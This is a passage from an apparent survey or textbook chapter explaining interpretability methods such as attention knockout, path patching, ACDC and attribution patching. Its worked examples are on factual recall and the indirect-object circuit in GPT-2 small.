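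The model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". The researchers copied the state at "Angela Merkel" after some layer into all higher layers at those tokens, to prevent further processing of the name. They then looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". On average, this was layer 4.6 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 in Qwen.

Next they tried to skip layers below that point. They passed the state at the name directly from one retained layer to the next, and filled the layers in between with activations from a run on "Bill Gates", whose mother tongue is English. If the answer remained "German", those layers weren't needed for it. The search skipped as many layers as possible at each step.

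The resulting paths averaged 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. In Qwen, 78.6% of paths skipped at least one layer, compared with only 33.1% in LLaMA. The title's term "non-contiguous" therefore describes Qwen's paths much better than LLaMA's.

Most prompts had redundant paths. When the search could end at any depth, it found a different working path for 80.1% of prompts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of prompts, the early part of one path also worked with the late part of the other.

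The state at the end of a path was often not enough to produce the answer. When the researchers kept only that state for the higher layers and replaced all the earlier states with "Bill Gates" activations, LLaMA failed to give the answer for 44.5% of its usual paths and Qwen for 56.1%. Later tokens apparently draw on the subject at several depths, so explaining recall by a single early site seems too simple.

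Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works when it changes a step the computation must pass through, wherever the fact is stored. That would explain the results of Hase and colleagues, but Hochman's team edited no weights to test it. They also caution that the alternative paths may not be used in an ordinary run. The depth of those paths depends on the method. When the skipped layers received the last retained state instead of "Bill Gates" activations, LLaMA's alternative paths ended near layer 18, four layers later. A path counts as sufficient if the model's top answer is still "German", even if the probability of "German" drops a good deal.

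### Searching for components that matter together

A window of ten adjacent layers cannot isolate a set of layers with gaps in it, but testing every possible set is infeasible. DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, has 4,608 MLP neurons, counting each number in the MLP layers' outputs as a neuron, and these form more than 10 million pairs alone.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, search for a good set by gradient descent. They give each component a setting *m* between 0 and 1. At 0 the component keeps its own activation, at 1 it takes the activation from the counterfactual run, and in between it takes a mixture. They then adjust all the settings together to minimize

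1 / (1 + joint effect) + λ₁ × sum of *m* + λ₂ × sum of *m*(1 − *m*).

The λ₁ term favours small sets. The λ₂ term is largest at *m* = 0.5, so it pushes each component's *m* towards 0 or 1.

Choosing attention heads jointly made only a modest difference. In a gender-bias test on GPT-2 medium, the best 10% of heads chosen jointly had a joint effect of 0.203, while the heads with the largest individual effects gave 0.191. A greedy search that added one head at a time gave 0.208, but took almost six hours, compared with a minute and a half.

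The gap was wider for MLP neurons. To study factual recall, Yan and colleagues used CounterFact prompts with noised subjects but patched in the noising direction: they copied corrupted activations into the clean run and measured how far the correct answer's probability fell. In DistilGPT2, patching jointly chosen neurons lowered that probability more than patching the same number of neurons ranked individually. Ranking neurons one by one can therefore miss a set that matters as a whole.

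Whether the neurons interact is less certain. The evidence is that patching two components together often has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. But the paper measures bias as a ratio of probabilities, as Vig and colleagues did, so this difference can appear even if the components do not interact in the logits. The search also rewards any combination that disrupts the output, including mixes of clean and corrupted activations that no ordinary prompt would produce.

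### Patching weights instead of activations

All of these patches change a component's output, which depends on the input it received. An MLP layer may score highly because its own weights supply the fact or because it amplifies something an earlier layer supplied. In *Weight Patching* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues try to separate these two cases. They give the same prompt to a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions, and copy the weights of one head or neuron from that version into the base model.

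Their measure is how closely the state at one chosen layer points in an "instruction direction", the average difference between the trained model's states with and without the instruction. The score of a component is

(base with transplanted weights − base) / (trained − base).

Sun and colleagues compared weight patching with activation patching between the same two models, using six formatting instructions and pairs of Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. For an instruction to write in capital letters, activation patching in the 3-billion-parameter pair identified mostly attention heads in the middle layers. Weight patching identified neurons in early layers, and the two lists overlapped little. Ablating a few of the top heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons had a strong effect in both tests. Sun and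 colleagues infer that the neurons produce the signal and the heads collect it and pass it on.

They checked this by tracing back from the 20 highest-ranked heads to the neurons that supply them. On average, 34% to 37% of those neurons, depending on the model, were also on the weight-patching list. This overlap only partly supports the proposed order, and one would expect some overlap anyway because both lists draw on the same weight changes. The comparison may also understate the role of heads, since the researchers transplanted only two of each head's four weight matrices. They left out the other two because several heads can share them.

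The method is also slow. Testing every neuron exactly in the largest model took about 20 days of computing. A gradient estimate took 28 seconds, but only about half of its top 1,000 neurons matched those in the exact ranking.

Sun and colleagues did not test factual recall. Testing it with the Space Needle's location would require two models with the same architecture, only one of which had learned that location. A ROME-edited model and its original would give different answers, but their weights differ only where the researcher made the edit.

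## Factual recall again: blocking attention between token positions

Meng and colleagues proposed that attention in higher layers copies information about the subject to the end of the prompt, but their experiment with noised subjects did not test this. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) tested the proposal with attention knockout, which prevents one token position from attending to another in chosen layers. Only attention moves information between positions, so attention heads must carry any information about the subject that reaches the final position.

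### Setting attention scores to minus infinity

A head at the final position computes a score for every position it can see, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. GPT-style models already hide later words by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes the weight exactly 0. Knockout does the same to earlier positions of the researcher's choice. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple", it works like this:

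1. Run the prompt normally and record the probability of "Apple".
2. Choose a layer and a window of layers around it.
3. Run the prompt again. In every head of those layers, set the scores from "by" to the tokens of "Beats Music" to minus infinity.
4. Compute (P blocked − P normal) / P normal.

If the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.20, the relative change is −60%. The method needs no second prompt and no noise, and all other positions can still attend to the subject.

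Geva and colleagues used windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL, which has 48, and five layers in GPT-J, which has 28. They tested each model on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly.

### Which routes matter at which depth

Blocking attention from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60% in both models. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. So the final position seems to take in the relation before the subject. The effect of blocking the subject appeared at the same depth whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence.

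The researchers also blocked attention to all of the subject's tokens except one. Leaving the last token visible usually preserved the prediction, while leaving only an earlier one visible typically reduced its probability by 50% to 100%. This agrees with Meng and colleagues' finding of an early site at the last subject token.

However, part of the 60% drop occurred because the subject comes first in many prompts, and blocking the first token hurt the prediction whatever that token was. When Geva and colleagues left the first position visible, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank to 40%. In GPT-J, the steady loss of about 20% from blocking the relation across layers 5 to 20 shrank to less than 5%. The two peaks remained, so this correction affects the sizes of the effects more than their order.

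### Enrichment, relation, extraction

Geva and colleagues combined these results with other experiments into an account of recall in three steps:

1. Early MLP layers enrich the state at the last subject token with many attributes of the subject.
2. Information about the relation moves to the final position.
3. Attention heads at the final position use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's state.

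To study enrichment, the researchers multiplied intermediate states by the unembedding matrix, as if the model stopped at that layer, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They measured what share of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. The average of the subject's embeddings gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL.

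Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP outputs at that token cut the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. This extends the site that Meng and colleagues found in the middle layers down to the early layers. But the measure counts related words even when they aren't correct facts about the subject. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta". Reading a state through the unembedding is also approximate, especially in early layers.

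For the extraction step, Geva and colleagues applied the same matrix to the combined output of each layer's attention heads at the final position. They counted an extraction when the top token was the model's eventual answer. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, mostly at the depths where blocking attention to the subject hurt predictions most. MLP outputs met the same criterion for only 31.3% of prompts. The heads did more than copy a finished answer, since the attribute ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's state.

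Extraction also depended on enrichment. When the researchers gave later attention layers a subject state from early in the network, the extraction rate fell by up to half. Using early states of the other words lowered the rate less, provided those states had passed through the first layer.

They then restricted what the final position could attend to.

| Positions visible to the final position | Extraction rate, GPT-2 XL | Extraction rate, GPT-J |
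|---|---|---|
| All | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| All except the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Only the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| All except itself | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| Only itself and the last subject token | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| All except itself and the last subject token | 32.8% | 40.3% |

Geva and colleagues infer from the GPT-2 XL figures that the critical information is centred on the last subject token and the final position. The GPT-J results support this less well, because leaving only those two positions visible gave a lower rate than blocking just those two. Blocking the final position from itself was also very damaging in both models. This is consistent with the final position already holding the relation by then, but it could equally reflect a general disturbance.

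Attention weights also seem to hold some factual associations. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose weights link a token of the subject to the attribute. For example, one head links "iPod" to "Apple".

Later work locates the steps differently. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes heads that pick "France" itself out of "The capital of France is" and pass it to later MLP layers, which amplify or erase individual heads' contributions. Geva and colleagues also saw some extraction by MLP layers, so both routes may exist in the same model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early MLP layers in GPT-based models, but finds that factual associations in Qwen-based models depend more on attention. The first step may therefore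 be specific to one family of models.

### Blocking one position amplifies the others

Suppose a head attends to three positions with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a researcher blocks the position with weight 0.5. The softmax still produces weights that sum to 1, so the other two double to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. A drop in the answer's probability could come from losing the blocked position or from the larger weights on the other two.

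In an invented case, the three positions would add 2, −1 and 0 to the logit of the answer if each had all the weight. Normally the head contributes

0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = 0.7.

After the knockout it contributes 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 = −0.6. The logit has fallen by 1.3, of which 1.0 is the lost contribution and 0.3 comes from doubling the weight on the second position. In general,

change = blocked weight × (average of the remaining positions − blocked position),

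where the average uses the remaining positions' weights. Here that is 0.5 × (−0.6 − 2) = −1.3. If the blocked position carries the same thing as the others, the change is zero however much attention it received. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026), which studies models that drop tokens from attention, likewise finds that rescaling the remaining weights can reduce the error or increase it.

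Two other methods avoid the rescaling. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) multiplies the weights by 0 or 1 after the softmax, which leaves 0.3 and 0.2 unchanged. Value zeroing keeps all the weights and zeroes the value vector, which is what a head copies from a position. Geva and colleagues describe value zeroing as having effectively the same blocking effect as their own method, which is true for the blocked position but not for the others. Neither alternative is neutral, because the weights that still contribute to the output sum to 0.5, whereas softmax weights always sum to 1.

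Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, applied both interventions to the marker that opens the input of π0.5, a model that controls robots. This marker receives a lot of attention, and the two methods lead to different conclusions about it. Blocking it before the softmax changed the output of the attention layers by 5.67 on average, compared with 2.96 for zeroing its value, but zeroing changed the robot's final action more. Over 250 simulated trials, zeroing raised the success rate by 13.2 percentage points (6.0 in a second run), while blocking raised it by 3.6, which could be chance.

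Rescaling may also explain why blocking the first position had such a large effect in Geva and colleagues' experiments, which they attribute to a positional bias in GPT-like models. Zheng and colleagues cite measurements from several language models in which the first token gets more than 30% of the attention on average in over 90% of heads. This token's value vector tends to be small, so it adds little to a head's output. But blocking a token that has 30% of the weight increases every other weight by 43%, and blocking one that has 80% makes the other weights five times as large.

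A common safeguard is to block other connections and compare the effects. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers, since a knockout alters the computation as well as the input. The control needs to remove a similar amount of attention, because blocking a random stretch of text with the same number of tokens but very little attention weight would hardly change the remaining weights.

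### Window size and indirect routes

Blocking attention in a single layer is often not enough, because the final position may get information about the subject in the layer before or after. Geva and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. The relation peak still came before the subject peak, except that blocking the relation in just one layer of GPT-2 XL had no noticeable effect, probably because the final position takes in the relation over several layers. Wider windows caused larger drops but located the effect less precisely, since a window of 21 layers covers three quarters of GPT-J.

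Blocking attention from the final position to the subject leaves indirect routes open, whichever layers the block covers. In "Beats Music is owned by", information about the subject can move to "owned" in one layer and from there to "by" in a later one. Knockout therefore measures only the effect of information that the final position gets directly from the subject, so a small effect doesn't mean that the subject is unimportant.

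Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, encountered this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that turns an image into tokens and processes them together with the text. For 250 yes/no examples, they placed the question either before or after the image and blocked the answer position in all 36 layers.

When the question came after the image, blocking the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points from 58.8%, and blocking the image changed nothing. When the question came before the image, blocking the question had almost no effect (+0.4 points), and blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. Blocking random text of the same length changed accuracy by less than a point in both arrangements.

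The researchers conclude that the answer position gets information directly from the question only when the question comes last. They also point out that this information can still reach the answer position through the tokens in between. When the question comes first, every image token can attend to it, so some of the 9.6 points may reflect information about the question carried by the image tokens.

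### When a model has a second route

Teams that used knockouts to study visual questions reached opposite conclusions. One found that information about objects moves directly from the image tokens to the final position, and another found that visual information always passes through the question's text tokens first. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) compared knockout with activation patching to find out why, mainly in Qwen3-VL-4B, in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*.

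Researchers gave a vision-language model pairs of images with the same question but different answers, and copied the states of the text tokens from one run into the other at every layer. The image tokens then pointed to one answer and the text tokens to the other. When the model had to name an object in a photograph, its answer matched the image tokens 96.7% of the time. When it had to say where one object was relative to another, its answer matched the text tokens 91.4% of the time. So under normal conditions, the model gets information about objects directly from the image tokens and information about spatial relations through the text tokens.

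Then they blocked each route in all layers. The table gives the change in accuracy on photographs, in percentage points.

| Task | Final position blocked from image | Question blocked from image |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relation between two objects | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Position of one object | +3.6 | −18.3 |

Patching had just shown that the model relies on the direct route to name objects, but the knockout alone would make that route seem irrelevant. This is probably because the text tokens hold a second copy of the information. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the photograph with random noise and supplied only the text tokens' states from the original run, the model still named 81.9% of the objects correctly.

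Accuracy may hide some of the damage, which Geva and colleagues would have detected because they measured probability. Blocking the final position from reading the question lowered accuracy on spatial relations by only 1.5 points, even though these relations supposedly depend on that step. Salazar and colleagues suspect that the information travelled through special formatting tokens, which they had left unblocked, but they don't rule out that the model switched to the direct route.

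A knockout experiment can show a small effect because the information takes a second route. Geva and colleagues found large drops in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so any other routes from the subject to the answer did not make up for the loss of the direct one.

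## Indirect objects in GPT-2 small: patching single paths between components

An attention knockout usually blocks every head between two positions, so it can show that information moves from one word to another but not which heads carry it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the individual heads that GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, uses to pick the right name to finish a sentence. They introduced path patching for this, which changes a head's output only in the input to certain later components.

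### The task

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, because she receives the drink, and John is the subject. This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), has a simple solution, which is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

The researchers generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit for the correct name was higher than its logit for the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, so much of the rest went to words other than the two names.

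The corrupted prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name occurs twice, so the sentence has no single right answer. The task is still a common test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to compare prompts that GPT-2 small gets right with those it gets wrong.

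### Changing one connection at a time

Ordinary patching changes a head's output for everything that comes after it. Path patching has a sender, which is one head, and a receiver, which is an input to one or more later components. It works in the noising direction:

1. Run the model on the IOI prompt and on the three-name prompt, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the IOI prompt again. Give the sender its output from the three-name run, and hold every other head at its saved output from the IOI run.
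3. Recompute the receiver's input under these conditions and save it.
4. Run the IOI prompt once more, replace the receiver's input with the saved one, and let everything after it compute as usual.
5. Record how far the logit difference falls, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 stops them from passing the change on. Wang and colleagues did not hold the MLP layers fixed, so a "direct" path between two heads includes any route through the MLPs between them.

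The receiver can be a head's queries, keys or values. A head sets its attention weights by comparing the query vector at the current position with the key vector at each position it can attend to. Patching the queries or keys changes where the head attends, while patching the values changes what it copies.

An invented example shows what this adds to patching whole components. Components A and B both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In one network A acts through B: B copies A, and the logit difference is 4 × B. In another network A acts directly and B modulates it: each gets its value from the prompt separately, and the logit difference is 4 × A × B. Noising gives these logit differences:

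| What the researcher corrupts | A acts through B | A acts directly, B modulates it |
|---|---|---|
| A, for all later components | 0 | 0 |
| B, for all later components | 0 | 0 |
| A, only as B receives it | 0 | 4 |
| A, only as the output receives it | 4 | 0 |

Noising whole components gives the same result for both networks, but path patching distinguishes them. Denoising whole components would too, because restoring B alone brings back the answer only when A acts through B. But if a network combined both arrangements, restoring B would recover part of the effect, and the size of that part wouldn't show which connection was responsible.

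### Tracing the circuit back from the logits

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. A patch measures a head's direct effect on the logits when the receiver is the end of the residual stream. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) had a large positive effect. They attended mostly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59.

To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name mover heads. Two other heads also attend to the indirect object but lower its logit, so patching them raised the logit difference. They speculate that these negative name movers reduce the model's loss when it is wrong by keeping it from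 being too confident.

Next they used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads (S for subject). When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" and affect the answer by changing where the name movers attend, much as B modulates A in the example.

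The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the repeated name or its position. To separate the two, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from prompts with different names, swapped positions, or both. A simple sum fits the results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name.

Each variable is 1 for the original information and −1 for reversed information, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. When both are reversed, the formula predicts −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Position matters more than the name, so these heads mostly pass on a pointer to where the repeated name first occurred.

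The S-inhibition heads get this pointer through their values, from the outputs of heads at the second "John". Some of those heads attend to the first "John" and others to the word after it. The second pattern is typical of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. At the second A in "A B … A", they attend to B. They find B using the output of previous-token heads, which have already added information at B that A came before it. The complete circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads.

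| Type of head | Number | Works at | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Word after first "John" | First "John" | Records the preceding word |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Word after first "John" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Final word | Second "John" | Turns name movers away from "John" |
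| Name mover | 3 | Final word | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final word | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Final word | Varies | Takes over when the name movers are ablated |

One of the duplicate-token heads and two of the induction heads fit their labels only loosely, because their attention is more spread out. The circuit leaves out the MLP layers. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all the later layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

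If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the prompts, the share of prompts where "John" scored higher than "Mary" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

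### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of a circuit. F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model, and F(C) is that of the circuit. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over three-name prompts. They did the same for the circuit's heads at positions where those heads have no role.

Faithfulness asks how close the circuit comes to the model:

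|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46.

This is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference, a figure that depends partly on the replacement value.

A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers, did even better on this test, with a gap of 0.1. Leaving out helpful heads lowers the logit difference and leaving out harmful ones raises it, so omissions can offset each other. Removing just the two negative heads from the full circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, higher than the whole model's.

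Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model still match after the researcher removes the same set of heads K from both:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

Suppose a model has two parallel routes to the answer, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only one of them is faithful, but removing that route from both the circuit and the model makes the circuit fail while the model still answers correctly. For the IOI circuit, removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps between the circuit's performance and the model's. A search that built up the removed set K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete. These sets mixed several types of head, which makes it hard to tell what is missing.

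Minimality asks whether each head *v* is needed. For each head there should be a set K for which removing *v* as well makes a difference:

|F(C without K and *v*) − F(C without K)|.

For one S-inhibition head, K is the other three. The logit difference is 1.01 without those three and 0.24 without all four. This head therefore contributes 0.77, or 22% of 3.56. Every head in the circuit contributed at least 1%, but two of the backup heads contributed only 0.04. The test is lenient because the researchers could choose a different K for each head to make its contribution visible.

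### Testing a set of paths together

Because F is an average, a circuit can seem faithful when its logit difference is too high on some prompts and too low on others. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) criticize the faithfulness score for this reason in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* and recommend measuring the discrepancy on each prompt before averaging.

Wang and colleagues corrupt one connection, freeze the other heads, and measure how much the behaviour degrades. Path patching has also been extended to any set of paths. In this general version, the researcher hypothesizes which paths from input to output matter, then gives all the others a different input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should barely change.

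Take a network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, that each add to a residual stream:

output = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*.

The input *x* appears four times, once for each path through the network. To test whether *f*₁ uses the output of *f*₀, the researcher changes only the *x* in the first *f*₀(*x*). The network then computes *f*₀ twice, on different inputs, so there is no need to freeze anything.

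Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the standard account of induction heads in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. On their scale, 0% is as inaccurate as assuming the induction heads do nothing, and 100% is a perfect match on every example. The standard account scored 28.2%. Adding paths that let the heads use several recent words, among other things, raised the score to 73.5%. One of the heads also made the model more likely to predict words that had appeared earlier, even when no sequence was repeating.

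A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but other paths may also contribute. For example, if a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical components, any majority of them gets a perfect score, even with the rest left out. The completeness test looks for such omissions.

### Pruning connections automatically

Wang and colleagues chose each sender and receiver by hand, which is slow in a model with more than 32,000 connections between components. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC:

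1. Start with the whole network and go through its components from the output back to the input.
2. For each connection into a component, replace what passes along it with the value from a corrupted run.
3. Measure how far the output distribution has moved from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.
4. If the divergence has grown by less than a chosen threshold, leave the connection corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.

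In one run on 50 IOI prompts, ACDC kept nine heads, all of them among the 26 in the original circuit. The run took eight minutes on one graphics processor, though runs that kept many more connections could take hours. The run missed the negative name movers, but with a much lower threshold ACDC found them, along with some heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, ACDC never found the negative heads, whose removal raises the logit difference.

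The search is greedy, meaning ACDC never reconsiders a connection it has removed. If two connections carry the same information, ACDC removes the one it tests first, because the other still works, and then has to keep the other. The result can be faithful but incomplete. The order of testing affected the outcome in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments.

### Estimating patches from gradients

ACDC still needs a separate run for every connection. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, avoids this by estimating the effect of a patch from the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes as each number in an activation changes:

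change in metric ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient in the clean run.

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) in the clean run and (1, 3) in the corrupted run, and the gradient of the logit difference is (1.5, −0.5). The estimate is

(−1 × 1.5) + (2 × −0.5) = −2.5.

The method needs so few runs because one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads in their translation model with nearly the same calculation, using zero as the replacement.

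Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to connections, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). For a connection from component *u* to component *v*,

score = (corrupted output of *u* − clean output of *u*) · gradient with respect to the input of *v*.

This works because the input of *v* is a sum that includes the output of *u*, so a change in that output changes the input by the same amount. EAP then keeps the connections whose scores have the largest absolute values.

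EAP matched the circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, although circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard. EAP's estimates were inaccurate, explaining only 27% of the variance in the effects of actual patches in a small model that completes Python documentation. Rough estimates can still rank the important connections near the top, which is all the comparison requires. In the same model, running ACDC on the connections that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone.

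### Flat gradients and cancelling effects

A gradient describes only what happens near the clean activation. This is a problem when attention is saturated, meaning that a head gives almost all its weight to one position and small changes in its scores make little difference. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the difference between their scores falls from 6 in the clean run to −6 in the corrupted run. The weight on the preferred position falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a drop of 0.995 before rounding. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the estimated drop is

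12 × 0.0025 = 0.03.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found many errors of this kind among queries and keys in the open model Pythia-12B. Their corrected method, AtP\*, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only to estimate their effect on the output. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The estimate can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, a head might raise the logit difference by 3.0 directly and lower it by 2.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the estimate exaggerates the indirect effect by 20%, it becomes −3.0, and the estimated total is zero. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that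 carries part of the indirect effect disrupts the cancellation, so the head gets a nonzero estimate. Kramár and colleagues highlight three components that this correction recovered. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation, but the third had no direct effect, so its errors must have another cause.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to rank components, then patching the highest-ranked ones to find any whose effects were overestimated. To check for important components that were ranked too low, they patch random groups of the rest, which gives a statistical limit on how large any missed effect is likely to be. Patching every component individually is infeasible in large models. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a 1,024-token prompt.

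To deal with flat gradients, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduces EAP-IG (IG for integrated gradients), which mixes the embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in different proportions, runs the model on each mixture, and averages the gradients. Five steps were enough in practice. In the example of the saturated head, if the score difference rose evenly from −6 to 6 in five steps, the average slope would be 0.082 and the estimated drop 12 × 0.082 = 0.98, close to the true 0.995. The drawback is that the model runs on mixtures that match no real text.

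Unlike plain EAP, EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as the metric. Plain EAP takes the gradient at the clean run, where the divergence from the clean run is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is zero too.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and actual patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI. Circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP, although circuits from actual patching were sometimes more faithful than both. EAP's circuits were less faithful on many of the tasks even though they shared most of their components with circuits found by patching, which suggests that a circuit can contain most of the right heads without reproducing the behaviour.

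Researchers have since applied EAP-IG to other behaviours. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), for instance, uses it to look for the connections that make language models overstate their confidence. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and EAP-IG both still require a corrupted prompt aligned with the clean one, so researchers must design a suitable contrast for every new task.

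## The same experiments with other corrupted prompts and other metrics

Meng and colleagues corrupted their prompts with noise and measured the probability of the answer. Wang and colleagues corrupted theirs by using other names and measured the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda reran both studies with both kinds of corruption and several metrics to see how much the findings depend on these choices. They used models of up to 6 billion parameters and patched only in the denoising direction.

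### Noise or another subject

Replacing a subject instead of adding noise to it requires pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens and different answers, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football). The researchers built 145 pairs from Meng and colleagues' data and used each prompt once as the clean one and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts. For comparison, the researchers also ran the prompts with noise of the same strength as in the original study.

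In both versions they restored five adjacent MLP layers at the last subject token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, as in the original traces, but had no clear peak with a replaced subject, whichever metric they used. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject.

Noise removes everything the name conveyed, including that Honus Wagner is a person and an athlete, while substituting "Don Shula" keeps those facts and changes only the individual. Some of the peak under noise could therefore come from layers that recognize athletes in general. It could also come from the noise itself, which puts the network in states it would not reach on real text. Zhang and Nanda suspect the second explanation but do not claim that the original peak is an illusion.

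Noise does not always give the higher peak. On short arithmetic problems in GPT-J, the largest model tested, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did for addition and subtraction. For multiplication, the two methods gave about equally sharp peaks.

### Single layers and windows

Patching one MLP layer at a time in GPT-2 XL produced at most a weak peak in the middle layers, with either corruption and with either probability or logit difference as the metric. Meng and colleagues had restored ten layers at once. If a window's effect were the sum of its layers' effects, adding up the single-layer results would reproduce it. Zhang and Nanda added them up using noise and probability, as in Meng and colleagues' original experiment.

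| Layers in the window | Peak from patching them together, relative to the summed peak |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

They offer two explanations. Several layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone. Alternatively, restoring only one layer may leave its neighbours adding corrupted information that restoring a window of layers would replace.

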